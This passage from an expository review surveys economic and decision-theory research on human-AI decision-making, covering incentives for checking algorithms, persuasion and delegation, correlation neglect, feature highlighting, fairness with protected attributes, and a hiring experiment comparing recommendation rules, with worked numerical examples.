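Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate pay schemes have the same problem. If pay can never be negative, depends only on accuracy, and never falls when a person gets one more answer right, the cost of sustaining a given effort grows without limit as the algorithm's error rate approaches zero. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an earlier version of the result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. The problem is serious only where a rare error is very costly. If the algorithm is wrong once in a thousand cases, catching half its errors prevents one mistake in every two thousand cases, and for many decisions a company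 could sensibly let people stop checking.

Where it can't, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The company tells the checker that, say, 5% of the outputs she sees will be deliberately wrong, and pays her a bonus of 10 for each one she corrects. The best level of effort for her is now 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, however accurate the algorithm is on real cases, and the expected bonus is only 0.25 per case. The company already knows the right answers to the planted cases, so it can correct any error she misses.

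Planted errors motivate the checker to examine the advice, as a deliberately worse tool was supposed to, while real cases still get the best advice available. She also knows in advance that some errors will be planted. But planted errors work only if she can't recognise them without checking, and the company needs cases with known answers. A hospital can reuse old scans on which the software went wrong. A recruiter has far fewer suitable cases, since nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. So far the evidence comes from simulations in which the checkers behave as the model assumes.

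### When the person wants something else

Even a hard-working manager may have different goals from the company. The company can then try to influence her decisions by choosing what information she gets. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) provides the standard model, using the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict.

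Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Each of those 60 defendants then has a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts them all.

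The prosecutor has to report whatever the investigation finds, and the judge knows how he designed it. When it points to guilt, she can't do better than convict, yet she is right about 70 of the 100 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted them all. How much a sender should reveal depends on how his payoff changes with the receiver's belief. Full disclosure is best if he gains on average when the receiver's beliefs spread out towards certainty (a convex payoff), and no disclosure is best if he loses (a concave one).

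In *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, Xu (2024) models an organisation that designs an algorithm, sees its prediction, and then either acts on it or leaves the decision to someone with private information and different priorities. In the judge and prosecutor example, by contrast, the judge has no information of her own and the prosecutor can't convict anyone himself.

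The hiring example, again with invented numbers, illustrates her results. The interviews and costs (€30,000 for a bad hire, €20,000 for a missed good worker) are unchanged, so the company's threshold is still 60%. But the manager now fears bad hires more and requires 70%.

An applicant with a score of 0.7 has an 84% chance of being good after a strong interview and a 50% chance after a weak one. The manager and the company would make the same decision in both cases, so the company gains by letting her decide. With a score of 0.8, the chances are 90% and 63%, and at 63% she rejects someone the company would hire. Of 100 such applicants, 38 interview weakly, and 24 of those are good. Rejecting the 38 costs the company €480,000, while hiring them would cost it €420,000, so it would do better to hire all 100 without asking her.

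Xu proves that leaving the decision to the person is strictly better only if her private information could lead her to either action and the company, knowing what she knows, would agree with her either way. Otherwise it makes no difference or does harm. Requiring a person to decide every case therefore lowers decision quality in some of them, unless her goals match the company's exactly or her information can settle a case beyond doubt. Xu cites Article 14 of the EU AI Act as such a requirement, although it doesn't require a person to decide every case.

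A better-informed manager can also be worse for the company. Suppose interviews were less revealing, so that a weak one multiplied the odds by 2/3 instead of 3/7. An applicant scored 0.8 would still have a 73% chance after a weak interview, and the manager would hire everyone, as the company wants. With the more revealing interviews, a weak one lowers that chance to 63%, and she rejects applicants the company would still want to hire. If interviews were revealing enough to lower it to 50%, the company would agree with her rejections and gain from them. The harm occurs only in the middle range, and only if the company has to leave the decision to her.

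Xu's most surprising result is that the most informative algorithm may not be the best one. Suppose a company has 1,120 applicants, of whom 60% are good. Its most informative algorithm gives 420 of them a score of 0.85 and the other 700 a score of 0.45. The manager hires all the high scorers, since even after a weak interview their chance of being good is just above 70%. She rejects all the low scorers, since a strong interview raises their chance only to 66%. The company would have hired the low scorers who interviewed strongly.

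Now suppose the company reports only "high" or "low", and moves 100 randomly chosen high scorers into the "low" group. That group then has 800 people, half of them good, and a strong interview raises a candidate's chance of being good to exactly 70%. The manager hires those who interview well, so her interviews influence the decisions again.

| What the company does | Cost of hiring mistakes |
|---|---|
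| Shows no score | €8.06 million |
| Shows the accurate score | €8.19 million |
| Moves 100 high scorers into the "low" group | €7.44 million |
| Shows the accurate score and aligns the manager's threshold with its own | €7.25 million |

The accurate score does worse than no score. The best design in Xu's model gives the strongest possible information about who is very likely to be good and withholds some information on the other side. Her results assume that the person combines the evidence correctly, so they show that assisted decisions can disappoint even without reasoning mistakes. Real managers also make those mistakes, so it is hard to tell how much of any actual disappointment comes from conflicting goals.

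The blurred design has drawbacks that don't appear in the table. About 25 good applicants with high scores lose a job because the company used them to make the "low" group look better. The manager also has to know and believe the new rule. If she thinks "low" still means 45%, she rejects all 800, and the cost rises to €9.44 million. Xu leaves open whether users would detect an algorithm designed to steer them and stop trusting it.

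### When a misaligned algorithm helps

Algorithms often choose which options a person sees, as when a map service proposes routes. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the person can then gain from an algorithm whose ranking differs from her own. In the paper's example, a driver choosing among three routes picks the best 90% of the time and mistakes the second-best for the best 10% of the time. An algorithm that shared her ranking would show her the best two routes, and she would still choose the wrong one 10% of the time. An algorithm that ranked the worst route second would show her the best and the worst, and she would choose correctly every time.

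The disagreement helps if it swaps the options worth least to her, because this removes tempting near misses, but moving her favourite down the ranking always hurts her. If she can barely tell the options apart, most kinds of disagreement hurt her, because she may well choose the poor option on the screen. An algorithm that knew the best route for certain could show her only that one, so the result matters mainly when the algorithm is unsure or one design has to serve many people.

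Song and colleagues find that, for a varied group, the design with the highest total benefit can leave a minority worse off than they would be without an algorithm. Adding some randomness to what the algorithm shows can sometimes let everyone gain, though the total benefit is usually lower.

### Choosing between information, pay and authority

The most direct remedy, where the designer has the power, is to change who decides. In the example with a score of 0.8, the company hires those applicants itself. Where the law or the organisation's own rules require a person to make every decision, the designer can still change that person's information and pay.

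*Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) shows that, for a broad class of problems, choosing what to tell a biased person has the same mathematical structure as choosing which actions to allow her. In both, giving her more freedom lets her use what she knows but also lets her bias affect the decision more. Theorists can therefore use a solution to one problem to solve the other. The result doesn't guarantee that a particular company that gives up authority can regain the same control by choosing what information to share.

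Pay can reduce the conflict by aligning the manager's goals with the company's. In the table above, a manager who shared the company's threshold would save it €195,000 more than the blurred score does, so a bonus that achieved this would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. It would also remove the need to mislabel applicants. But the company can reward the right decisions only where it sees the outcomes.

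Liability can work like pay. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) studies a decision-maker who always prefers the algorithm to be wrong, because she outshines it if she is right and shares the blame with it if she is wrong. In one case, she is right 80% of the time on her own, and being wrong alone is, for instance, three times as bad for her as being wrong together with the algorithm. This difference is a form of recommendation dependence. When the algorithm's accuracy is just below 75%, she weighs its advice against her own judgement and is right 81% of the time. When it is just above 75%, she copies the algorithm in every case, and her accuracy drops to 75%, below the 80% she achieves alone.

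Making the algorithm slightly less accurate would bring her back to 81%. Removing the extra penalty for being wrong alone would do the same and let the company keep the better algorithm. Lagziel and Tsodikovich recommend adjusting liability or rewards in this way.

The organisation can also choose a different person. Senkov considers a company that leans towards one action before looking at a case and must rely on someone else to gather the facts. It should pick someone who leans less strongly than it does, because she starts out less sure of the answer and will look harder for evidence. In Senkov's model, choosing such a person works about as well as the best possible contract, costs nothing extra, and does better than restricting what she may decide. It also works if she only recommends an action and the company decides.

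## Models of complementary expertise: what each side knows and how much overlaps

Even a diligent manager who shares the company's goals gains nothing from an algorithm that provides only information she already has. Algorithms are usually tested on how often they are right on their own, which cannot show whether they add to what the manager knows.

### Two equally accurate algorithms

Suppose half of all applicants are good, and hiring a bad one costs as much as turning away a good one. An interview gives the manager three independent indications of whether the applicant is good, and each is right 70% of the time. If she goes with the majority, she is right 78.4% of the time.

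The company can buy one of two algorithms. The transcript algorithm reads a transcript of the interview and picks up the same three indications as the manager. The records algorithm reads employment records and picks up three separate indications that the manager never sees, each also right 70% of the time. Each algorithm goes with the majority of its three indications, so each is right 78.4% of the time.

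The transcript algorithm always agrees with the manager, so her accuracy stays at 78.4%. The records algorithm helps her when the interview was ambiguous. When all three indications from the interview agree, as they do in 37% of interviews, she is right 93% of the time and should keep her own view. In the other 63%, the indications split two to one and the majority is right only 70% of the time, so she does better to follow the algorithm. This raises her overall accuracy to 83.7%. Even a less accurate records algorithm, right 75% of the time, would raise it to about 82%.

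*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this added benefit the marginal value of the algorithm's information. It can also be much larger than the algorithm's value on its own. In the paper's example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an algorithm each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, using separate evidence. Among 100,000 people, the algorithm flags 70 who are sick and 999 who are healthy, so a flagged person has only a 6.5% chance of having the disease. A doctor who treats people only when disease is more likely than not would treat nobody on one flag, whether hers or the algorithm's. But 49 sick people and about 10 healthy ones are flagged by both, so a person with two flags has an 83% chance of having the disease.

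### Added information and distortion

Amin and colleagues split the effect of assistance into two parts:

gain from assistance = value of the added information − distortion in its use

The value of the added information is how much the person's expected loss would fall if she made the best possible use of the algorithm's output. It is never negative, because she could always ignore the output. The distortion is the extra expected loss from using the output less well than that. Assistance does harm when the distortion exceeds the value of the added information.

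They study correlation neglect, a distortion in which people treat shared evidence as separate. Suppose a strong interview puts an applicant's chance of being good at 70%, and an algorithm that read the transcript also gives 70%. The true chance is still 70%, but a manager who treats the score as separate evidence arrives at 84%, which was correct in the earlier case, where the two were separate. If a bad hire costs €80,000 and a missed good worker costs €20,000, she should hire only applicants whose chance of being good is above 80%, so her mistake leads her to hire people she should reject. For 100 such applicants, hiring costs the company €2.4 million, while rejecting them would have cost €1.4 million.

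To measure overlap, Amin and colleagues treat evidence as a pool of many small cues. The person has some and the algorithm has some. The overlap, λ, is the share of the algorithm's cues that the person already has. It is 0 if all the algorithm's cues are new to her and 1 if she already has them all.

An algorithm that improves by drawing more cues at random from the same pool gains new and familiar cues in constant proportions, so λ hardly changes. A hospital should therefore not expect less overlap from upgrading software that runs on the same records. To reduce overlap, it would need a new source of data or doctors who spend their time on information the records leave out.

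This example shows the effect of overlap. A manager has 50 cues about how well an applicant will perform, and her general knowledge of applicants is worth another 50 cues. She sees the algorithm's estimate but not the cues it is based on, 60% of which she already has. The table gives the average squared error, scaled so that knowing nothing about the individual applicant gives an error of 1. Without the algorithm, the manager's error is 0.500.

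| Algorithm's cues | Algorithm alone | Manager who allows for the overlap | Manager who ignores the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (6 shared) | 0.833 | 0.492 | 0.504 |
| 50 (30 shared) | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.467 |
| 75 (45 shared) | 0.400 | 0.397 | 0.433 |

With correlation neglect, the manager does slightly worse using the weakest algorithm than she does alone. The middle algorithm produces complementarity, since her 0.467 with its help is better than the 0.500 that she and the algorithm each achieve alone. The strongest algorithm helps her, but the company would do better using its estimate without her. A manager who allowed for the overlap would beat both benchmarks in every row.

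### When assistance helps, harms or produces complementarity

The general conditions use precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an error. Write τ_0 for the precision of general knowledge, τ_H for that of the person's evidence and τ_A for that of the algorithm's. A person who ignores the overlap has an average error of

1 / T + 2 × λ × τ_A / T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error she would have if all the evidence really were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Amin and colleagues compare this with 1 / (τ_0 + τ_H) for the person alone and 1 / (τ_0 + τ_A) for the algorithm alone, and derive these conditions:

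- If less than half of the algorithm's evidence is familiar to the person, assistance always improves her decisions, however weak the algorithm is.
- If more than half is familiar, assistance helps only when τ_A is greater than (2λ − 1) × (τ_0 + τ_H). A weaker algorithm does harm.
- Complementarity is possible only if λ is below 1/2 + τ_H / (2 × (τ_0 + τ_H)). Even then, the algorithm has to be strong enough to help her but not so strong that it does better without her.

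In the worked case, the highest overlap that allows complementarity is 75%. The best arrangement then depends on how many cues the algorithm has:

| Overlap | Manager alone is best | Manager with algorithm is best | Algorithm alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Up to about 128 cues | Above about 128 |
| 60% | Up to 20 cues | From 20 to about 60 | Above about 60 |
| 80% | Up to 50 cues | Never | Above 50 |

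Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the better choice if algorithms keep improving and people keep using them the same way. The second condition matters because, in their model, an algorithm never outperforms a person who combines the evidence correctly. Training that reduced double counting would therefore keep the person useful for longer.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, applies the idea to yes-or-no decisions. Its formula implies that double counting does little direct harm when both answers are equally likely and both errors are equally bad. A person who double counts but otherwise gives the algorithm its proper weight is then at most about 1.4 percentage points less accurate than she would be alone. Double counting mainly makes people too confident, and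 overconfidence does more harm when one error is much worse than the other, as with the €80,000 hires.

Kong and colleagues also find that giving the algorithm too little weight can partly offset double counting, so teaching people to trust it more may backfire where overlap is high. Their data come from ChatBench, in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from an older language model, either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI only about a quarter of the optimal weight. In a simulation, giving GPT-4o its optimal weight added another 2.6 points, while the gain for the weaker Llama model was close to zero. Overlap was fairly low in this setting, so the data provide much more evidence about under-response than about double counting.

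Amin and colleagues advise designers to train algorithms to predict what people miss. If the algorithm with 50 cues reported only what its 20 new cues implied, its own error would rise from 0.500 to 0.714, and it would look much worse in a standard test. But the manager's error would fall from 0.467 to 0.417, because the output would now be the separate evidence she already takes it to be.

To build such an algorithm, the designer has to find out what people already know, and records of past decisions reveal this only indirectly. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) identify a case where less knowledge is needed. If the algorithm tends to err in one direction when the person errs in the other, she can use its predictions in a way that guarantees an improvement, even if she is unsure how good each side's information is.

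### Pointing to facts instead of giving a verdict

A manager who sees only a score can't tell which facts it rests on, so she doesn't know whether she has already counted them. She can tell when the screen shows the fact itself, such as "three jobs in two years". Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study algorithms that pick a few facts from each file for the decision-maker to look at. She can verify these facts and combine them with what she knows, and they are true even if the algorithm chose them badly.

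Which facts are best to highlight depends on how the decision-maker interprets them. A naive reader takes the highlighted facts at face value and makes her best guess about the rest. A sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose those facts.

Suppose applicants have either no experience or nine years of it, and either hold a licence or don't, with all four combinations equally common. The screen has room for one fact. The algorithm displays the licence field when the applicant has exactly one of the two assets, and the experience field when the applicant has both or neither. A sophisticated reader who sees "licence: yes" infers from this rule that the applicant has no experience, and she can work out both facts in every case. A naive reader ignores the rule, so she guesses 4.5 years and is always off by 4.5 years. If the licence is counted as 0 or 1, her average squared error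 across all applicants is 10.25. It would be 0.25 if the screen always displayed experience.

A rule designed for sophisticated readers can therefore be disastrous for naive ones. But sophisticated readers could learn more from a cleverer rule than from a simple one. Guo and Spiess nevertheless recommend designing for naive readers, partly because the best rule for sophisticated readers is so hard to compute. Finding it is NP-hard even when the screen displays a single yes-or-no fact, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. For naive readers, the computer can try every small set of facts for each case.

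If the facts are unrelated yes-or-no items and the aim is to convey the whole file, the best rule for naive readers is to display the biggest surprises. When 95% of applicants have a driving licence, the screen should mention it only for an applicant who lacks one. A fixed list would instead show the facts that vary most between applicants. Suppose a file contains many facts, each true of one applicant in five, and the screen has room for a tenth of them. With a fixed list, the average squared error per fact is 0.144. Displaying surprises lowers it to 0.096 for a naive reader and to 0.080 for a sophisticated reader, who realises that some facts are not shown because they are false.

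When facts are related, an extra fact can mislead a naive reader. Suppose a third of applicants have only a certificate, a third have only a licence, and a third have neither. If an applicant has neither, showing the reader "no licence" raises the reader's estimate of the chance that the applicant has a certificate from 1/3 to 1/2, which is further from the truth.

Guo and Spiess tested highlighting on survey data for 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, with a simulated naive reader who had to estimate each home's price and other characteristics. With no facts, her loss was 1. Ten facts from a fixed list lowered it to 0.39, and ten chosen separately for each home lowered it to 0.16. Showing all 43 available facts lowered it only to 0.24, which Guo and Spiess attribute to weakly related facts adding noise to her price estimate. But the algorithm also used each home's actual price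 to choose facts, so it could pick ones that pushed her estimate towards the right answer. A hiring algorithm would not have the same advantage, because no one yet knows how an applicant will turn out.

A designer usually doesn't know what private information the reader has. Guo and Spiess prove that, for sophisticated readers, a rule designed for someone with no private information gives the best worst-case guarantee. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers, but the proof doesn't carry over to them.

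### Asking people only where they add something

The designer can also decide which parts of a case need a person at all. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, treat human judgement as information that costs money. An AI system first rates a case on several factors, and the organisation can then pay a person to assess a limited number of them. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking about a single factor is

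(weight of the person's new information in the outcome)² × (variance in her judgement that the AI's ratings cannot predict)

Suppose a reviewer's view of a paper's originality has a weight of 0.5 and an unpredictable variance of 4, while her view of the writing has a weight of 0.1 and an unpredictable variance of 9. Asking about originality is worth 1, and asking about the writing is worth 0.09. The AI is worse at predicting her view of the writing, but that view hardly affects the outcome, so directing people to the points where they disagree most with the AI would waste their time in this case.

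Tan and colleagues tested the rule on about 3,400 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. The task was to predict a paper's average reviewer score from assessments of ten aspects of the paper. GPT-5-mini's direct predictions were off by 1.91 points on average. A statistical model fitted to the AI's ratings of the ten aspects reduced the error to about 0.7, and adding one well-chosen human assessment brought it below 0.55. With the two GPT models, two or three human assessments predicted the score about as well as all ten did. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it took four or five. The rule most often selected assessments of the rigour of the evidence and the originality of the work.

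The largest improvement, from 1.91 to 0.7, needed no new human input on the paper in question. The test probably also overstates how much work the method would save. It used a language model to extract reviewers' opinions from their finished reviews, rather than asking them about only two or three aspects. These reviewers had presumably read the whole paper, and the target was their own score. Someone asked only about originality might still have to read most of the paper to answer.

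Tan and colleagues minimise the error in a predicted score, but an organisation usually has to choose an action. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that consulting a person is valuable only to the extent that her information would change the action. As in Xu's model, whether it would depends on the decision threshold as well as on what she knows. In the original hiring example, an applicant scored 0.9 still has a 79% chance of being good after a weak interview, so the interview can change the decision at a threshold of 80% but not at 60%. An organisation that sends people the cases they know most about may therefore consult them on cases where their opinions cannot change the decision.

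### Leaving a protected attribute out of the algorithm

People also bring mistaken beliefs to a decision, and an algorithm can correct those beliefs only if its output is relevant to them. This matters when a designer removes a protected attribute, such as gender or race, from an algorithm to make decisions fairer. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that this can make decisions less fair if the decision-maker still sees the attribute.

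In an invented example, a group of applicants has equal numbers of men and women, whose files are alike except for gender. The men go on to average 71 points in a performance review and the women 69. The manager expects 65 from the men and 55 from the women, so she underrates both groups and expects a gap of 10 points when the actual gap is 2. The algorithm has plenty of data and can report either one average for everybody or a separate average for each gender.

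| Who makes the estimate | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm without gender | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Algorithm with gender | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| Manager alone | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| Manager helped by the algorithm without gender | 75 | 65 | 10 |
| Manager helped by the algorithm with gender | 71 | 69 | 2 |

If the company used the algorithm's estimates directly, leaving gender out would remove the gap. When a manager makes the estimates, she learns from the single average of 70 that she was too pessimistic overall, but nothing about the difference between men and women. She raises both estimates by 10 points and keeps her mistaken gap. Giving her separate averages for men and women corrects the gap and makes her estimates more accurate, so the usual trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment disappears.

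Gillis and colleagues prove that the same reversal occurs more generally with enough data, provided the manager overestimates the gap and isn't too certain for evidence to change her mind. Her mistake must also be one of belief, because better information will not change a manager who simply prefers men. If past discrimination has distorted the performance reviews, separate averages would pass that distortion on to her. In some settings, the law forbids using the attribute at all. Removing close proxies for gender can cause the same problem as removing gender itself.

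Gillis and colleagues draw a parallel with "ban the box" policies, which some US jurisdictions have adopted to stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. A field experiment by Agan and Starr found that racial discrimination in callbacks increased after such policies took effect.

Their own experiment gives the theory mixed support. They asked 1,241 online participants to predict strangers' scores on a maths test from age, gender, education and an average score for other test-takers. Some participants saw averages for men and women combined, and others saw separate ones. When the researchers weighted the profiles to match the population of test-takers, participants with combined averages predicted lower scores for women than for men, although women had done better overall, and separate averages removed the difference in predictions.

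But when the men and women had the same mix of ages and education, participants with combined averages rated the two groups about equally. So they had misjudged how age and education relate to scores for each gender, rather than marking women down for being women. Separate averages led participants to rate women above men, which brought the ratings closer to the true scores but widened the gap between the groups.

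## A hiring experiment: recommending where people go wrong

Most organisations know more about what their staff decided than about what their staff knew at the time. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) show how to use records of past decisions to choose recommendations. They also ran an online hiring game in which they controlled what each side knew, so they could compare several rules with the best achievable result.

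### The hiring game

In the game, 1,083 participants from the recruitment site Prolific each decided whether to hire the same 25 invented applicants. An applicant's quality depended on the role they had applied for and on a personality type, which was a letter from A to E. Participants saw the role but not the type, and the algorithm had the type but not the role. Everyone could consult a picture of the whole pool, which had this make-up:

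| Personality type | Two Engineering applicants | Two Sales applicants | One Communications applicant | Good in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Bad | Bad | 2 of 5 |
| B | Good | Good | Bad | 4 of 5 |
| C | Good | Good | Bad | 4 of 5 |
| D | Good | Good | Good | 5 of 5 |
| E | Good | Bad | Good | 3 of 5 |

Someone who knew only the roles would do best to hire everyone in Engineering and Sales and reject everyone in Communications. That gives 19 correct decisions out of 25, or 76%. Someone who knew only the types would do best to reject type A and hire the rest, which also gives 19. Each side has information the other lacks, and role and type together determine the correct decision in every case.

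Participants earned $2.04 for about twelve minutes' work, plus a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct, so the two kinds of mistake cost them the same. They never found out which decisions were right, so they couldn't learn from experience during the game.

### What a recommendation changes

McLaughlin and Spiess describe each case by three potential decisions: what the participant would do after "hire", after "don't hire", and after no recommendation. Only one of these ever happens. The decision without a recommendation is the active decision, and the other two can relate to it in four ways:

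| Response | After "don't hire" | After no recommendation | After "hire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Active decision | Active decision | Active decision |
| Comply | Reject | Active decision | Hire |
| Defy | Hire | Active decision | Reject |
| Change | Opposite of active decision | Active decision | Opposite of active decision |

They assume that a recommendation never pushes people in the opposite direction. This assumption, which they call monotonicity, excludes the last two rows. It is reasonable for most sensible rules, but not all. For example, if an algorithm made recommendations only on bad applicants, a manager who noticed would reject anyone with a recommendation, even a "hire", and hire anyone without one.

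In causal inference terms, the recommendation is an instrument, meaning it affects the outcome only by changing the decision. A lottery for places on a training course is another instrument, if winning affects people's earnings only by getting them onto the course. The assumption fails if the recommendation also changes how a decision turns out. For instance, a manager who hires someone against the recommendation might supervise that person more closely, which might improve their work.

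Now count a good hire as +1, a bad hire as −1 and a rejection as 0. The value of a rule is

value of the active decisions + effect of hiring the people whom "hire" brings in − effect of hiring the people whom "don't hire" keeps out

A recommendation adds value only when it changes the decision. For type E, the better recommendation is therefore "don't hire", even though three of the five applicants are good. An algorithm deciding alone would hire all five, with an average effect of +0.2. But two of the good ones are engineers, whom a sensible participant hires whatever the algorithm recommends. The recommendation can change the decision only on the other three, and two of those are bad, so hiring them has an average effect of −0.33.

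### Four rules and their results

McLaughlin and Spiess randomly gave each participant one of four rules or, in a control group, no recommendations:

| Rule | A | B and C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| Complementary | Don't hire | Hire | Hire | Don't hire |
| Triage | Don't hire | Silent | Hire | Hire |
| Complementary triage | Don't hire | Silent | Hire | Don't hire |

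Each rule would be best if people behaved in a particular way. The predictive rule, which is the automation benchmark, is best if people follow every recommendation and would choose at random without one. The complementary rule is best if people do the same, except that they always hire engineers. The triage rule is best if people follow every recommendation they get and use the role well when they get none. Complementary triage is best if people do the same as under the triage rule, except that they always hire engineers.

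The framework splits the value of a rule into two parts. The triage effect is the result if people followed every recommendation and decided the cases without one as they would have with no algorithm. The response effect is the gain or loss from people going against recommendations, or deciding the cases without one differently because the algorithm exists. In the table below, the third column is the triage effect, and the difference between the second and third columns is the response effect. The last column is the score of a participant who combined the role and the recommendation perfectly.

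| Rule | Correct decisions | If everyone followed the recommendations | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 69.5% | n/a | 76% |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 76% | 84% |
| Triage | 78.8% | 75% | 92% |
| Complementary triage | 80.1% | 71% | 96% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 72% | 92% |

The predictive rule helped people considerably, but only to the level the algorithm could have reached alone. The other three rules all did significantly better than 76%, so they achieved complementarity. The complementary rule would have done worse than the predictive one if people had always followed it, because it recommends rejecting two good engineers of type E. Participants gained almost ten percentage points by departing from it. They went against 26% of its recommendations, compared with 20% for the predictive rule, so here too people complied less with the better rule.

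### Why the simpler rule did as well as the best one

In theory, complementary triage should have performed best. It gives no recommendation only for types B and C, so a participant who checks the rule on her screen can work out that a Sales applicant without a recommendation is good and a Communications applicant without one is bad. She would make one mistake in 25 decisions, by rejecting the good Communications applicant of type E. In the experiment, complementary triage scored 1.5 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance.

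The control group's behaviour suggests why the theoretical advantage disappeared. Without recommendations, participants tended to hire applicants for a role about as often as such applicants were good. Sales applicants are good 60% of the time, so the best policy is to hire them all, which is right 60% of the time. Hiring a random 60% of them is right only 52% of the time. Matching the hiring rate to the share of good applicants in all three roles gives about 71% correct decisions, close to the control group's 69.5% and below the 76% possible with the best policy.

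People who decide this way miss much of what they could infer when the algorithm makes no recommendation. The complementary rule requires less of them. It recommends hiring types B and C, which is right for all four Sales applicants and wrong for the two in Communications. Participants also have to override it on engineers, but they know for certain that engineers are good. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that people chose well when to comply, made noisy decisions on their own, and did worse when the rule was complicated.

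Under the complementary rule, one in three Communications applicants with a "hire" recommendation is good, compared with one in two of those with a "don't hire" recommendation. A participant who worked this out would have reason to do the opposite of what the algorithm recommended, which casts doubt on the monotonicity assumption. This affects only five of the 25 applicants, but it shows that a sensible rule can, for part of the pool, recommend hiring the applicants who are less likely to be good.

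Many participants did not understand their rule. Of the 1,675 people who began the survey, McLaughlin and Spiess screened out about 35% because they failed a first quiz on how role and type determined quality. Those who got recommendations then answered three questions about their algorithm, and 376 of the 961 got at least one wrong. The other 585 did better with each of the three designed rules than with the predictive rule. The 376 did as well as the others with the predictive rule, but with the designed rules they did no better than the algorithm could alone.

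This fits the idea that people have to understand a rule to know when to override it. The comparison isn't randomised, though, because participants took the second quiz after receiving their rule, and a harder rule may have caused more of them to fail. The number of failures is still worrying, because these people had already passed one quiz and their rule was a list of five letters that stayed on the screen throughout. A real hiring algorithm may use hundreds of facts, and no employer could display its rule so simply.

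The game was also unusually favourable to complementary advice. The participants' information didn't overlap with the algorithm's, they were certain about two-fifths of the applicants, and the algorithm's information was most useful for the applicants they were unsure about. Real managers have no picture of the whole pool, and part of what they notice is already in the applicant's file. The experiment is good evidence that the automation benchmark can be the wrong recommendation and that people can benefit from a better one, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the benefit would be at work.

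### Learning from past mistakes

McLaughlin and Spiess designed the four rules with full knowledge of the pool, which no employer has. They therefore also ask what a company could do with records of unaided decisions. Suppose for now that the company knows each past applicant's file, what the manager decided, and whether the applicant was good or, if rejected, would have been. It doesn't know what the manager saw in the interview or how she would respond to advice.

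Their answer is to look for groups of similar files in which the manager made many mistakes of one kind, and to recommend the opposite of what she did. Write B for the cost of a bad hire and M for the cost of a missed good worker, as in the first hiring example. In its basic form, the rule for each group is:

- Recommend "hire" if, among the applicants she rejected, the share who would have been good is at least B / (B + M).
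- Recommend "don't hire" if, among the applicants she hired, the share who were bad is at least M / (B + M).
- Otherwise make no recommendation.

In the first example, B was €30,000 and M was €20,000, so the two cutoffs are 60% and 40%. The manager, deciding alone, hired everyone who interviewed strongly. Among applicants with a score of 0.3, she hired 42, and half of them were bad. That is above the 40% cutoff, so the algorithm should recommend rejecting this group. Among those with a score of 0.7, only 16% of the people she hired were bad, below the 40% cutoff, and only 50% of those she rejected were good, below the 60% cutoff, so the algorithm should make no recommendation. This is the design that cut the company's costs from €1.5 million to €1.29 million, and the company could have found it without knowing anything about the interviews.

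The rule guarantees the best worst-case result across all the ways people might respond that fit the records and the assumptions. One assumption is monotonicity. Another is that active decisions are on average no worse than the decisions people made before the algorithm existed. The rule also assumes that people follow at least some of the recommendations that would correct a mistake, and that they are at least κ times as likely to follow a recommendation that corrects a mistake as one that creates a new one.

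The number κ therefore measures how well people choose when to comply. Suppose a manager rejected 100 applicants, 40 of whom would have been good hires, and the algorithm recommends hiring all of them. Suppose also that hiring a bad applicant is as harmful as rejecting a good one. If she follows half of the recommendations regardless of quality, κ is 1, and she adds 20 good hires and 30 bad ones, so the algorithm's advice does harm overall. If she follows the recommendation for 60% of the good applicants and 30% of the bad ones, κ is 2, and the same advice helps because she adds 24 good hires and 18 bad ones.

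With κ included, the cutoff for recommending "hire" becomes B / (B + κ × M), and the cutoff for "don't hire" becomes M / (M + κ × B). A higher κ lowers both cutoffs, so the algorithm makes more recommendations and relies on people to refuse the bad ones. If a group passes both cutoffs, the algorithm makes the recommendation with the larger guaranteed gain.

When κ is 1, the rule is the same as triage. In the worst case, people comply as often where they were right as where they were wrong, so the cases where they comply are representative of the group. The designer then only has to compare the person's past record on the group with the result of following the recommendation.

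### What the rule finds in the experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess applied this method to the control group, as if they knew nothing about the roles. These are its unaided decisions:

| Personality type | Share hired | Share good among those rejected | Share bad among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 67% | 6% | 43% |
| B | 68% | 52% | 7% |
| C | 65% | 58% | 8% |
| D | 68% | 100% | 0% |
| E | 67% | 53% | 36% |

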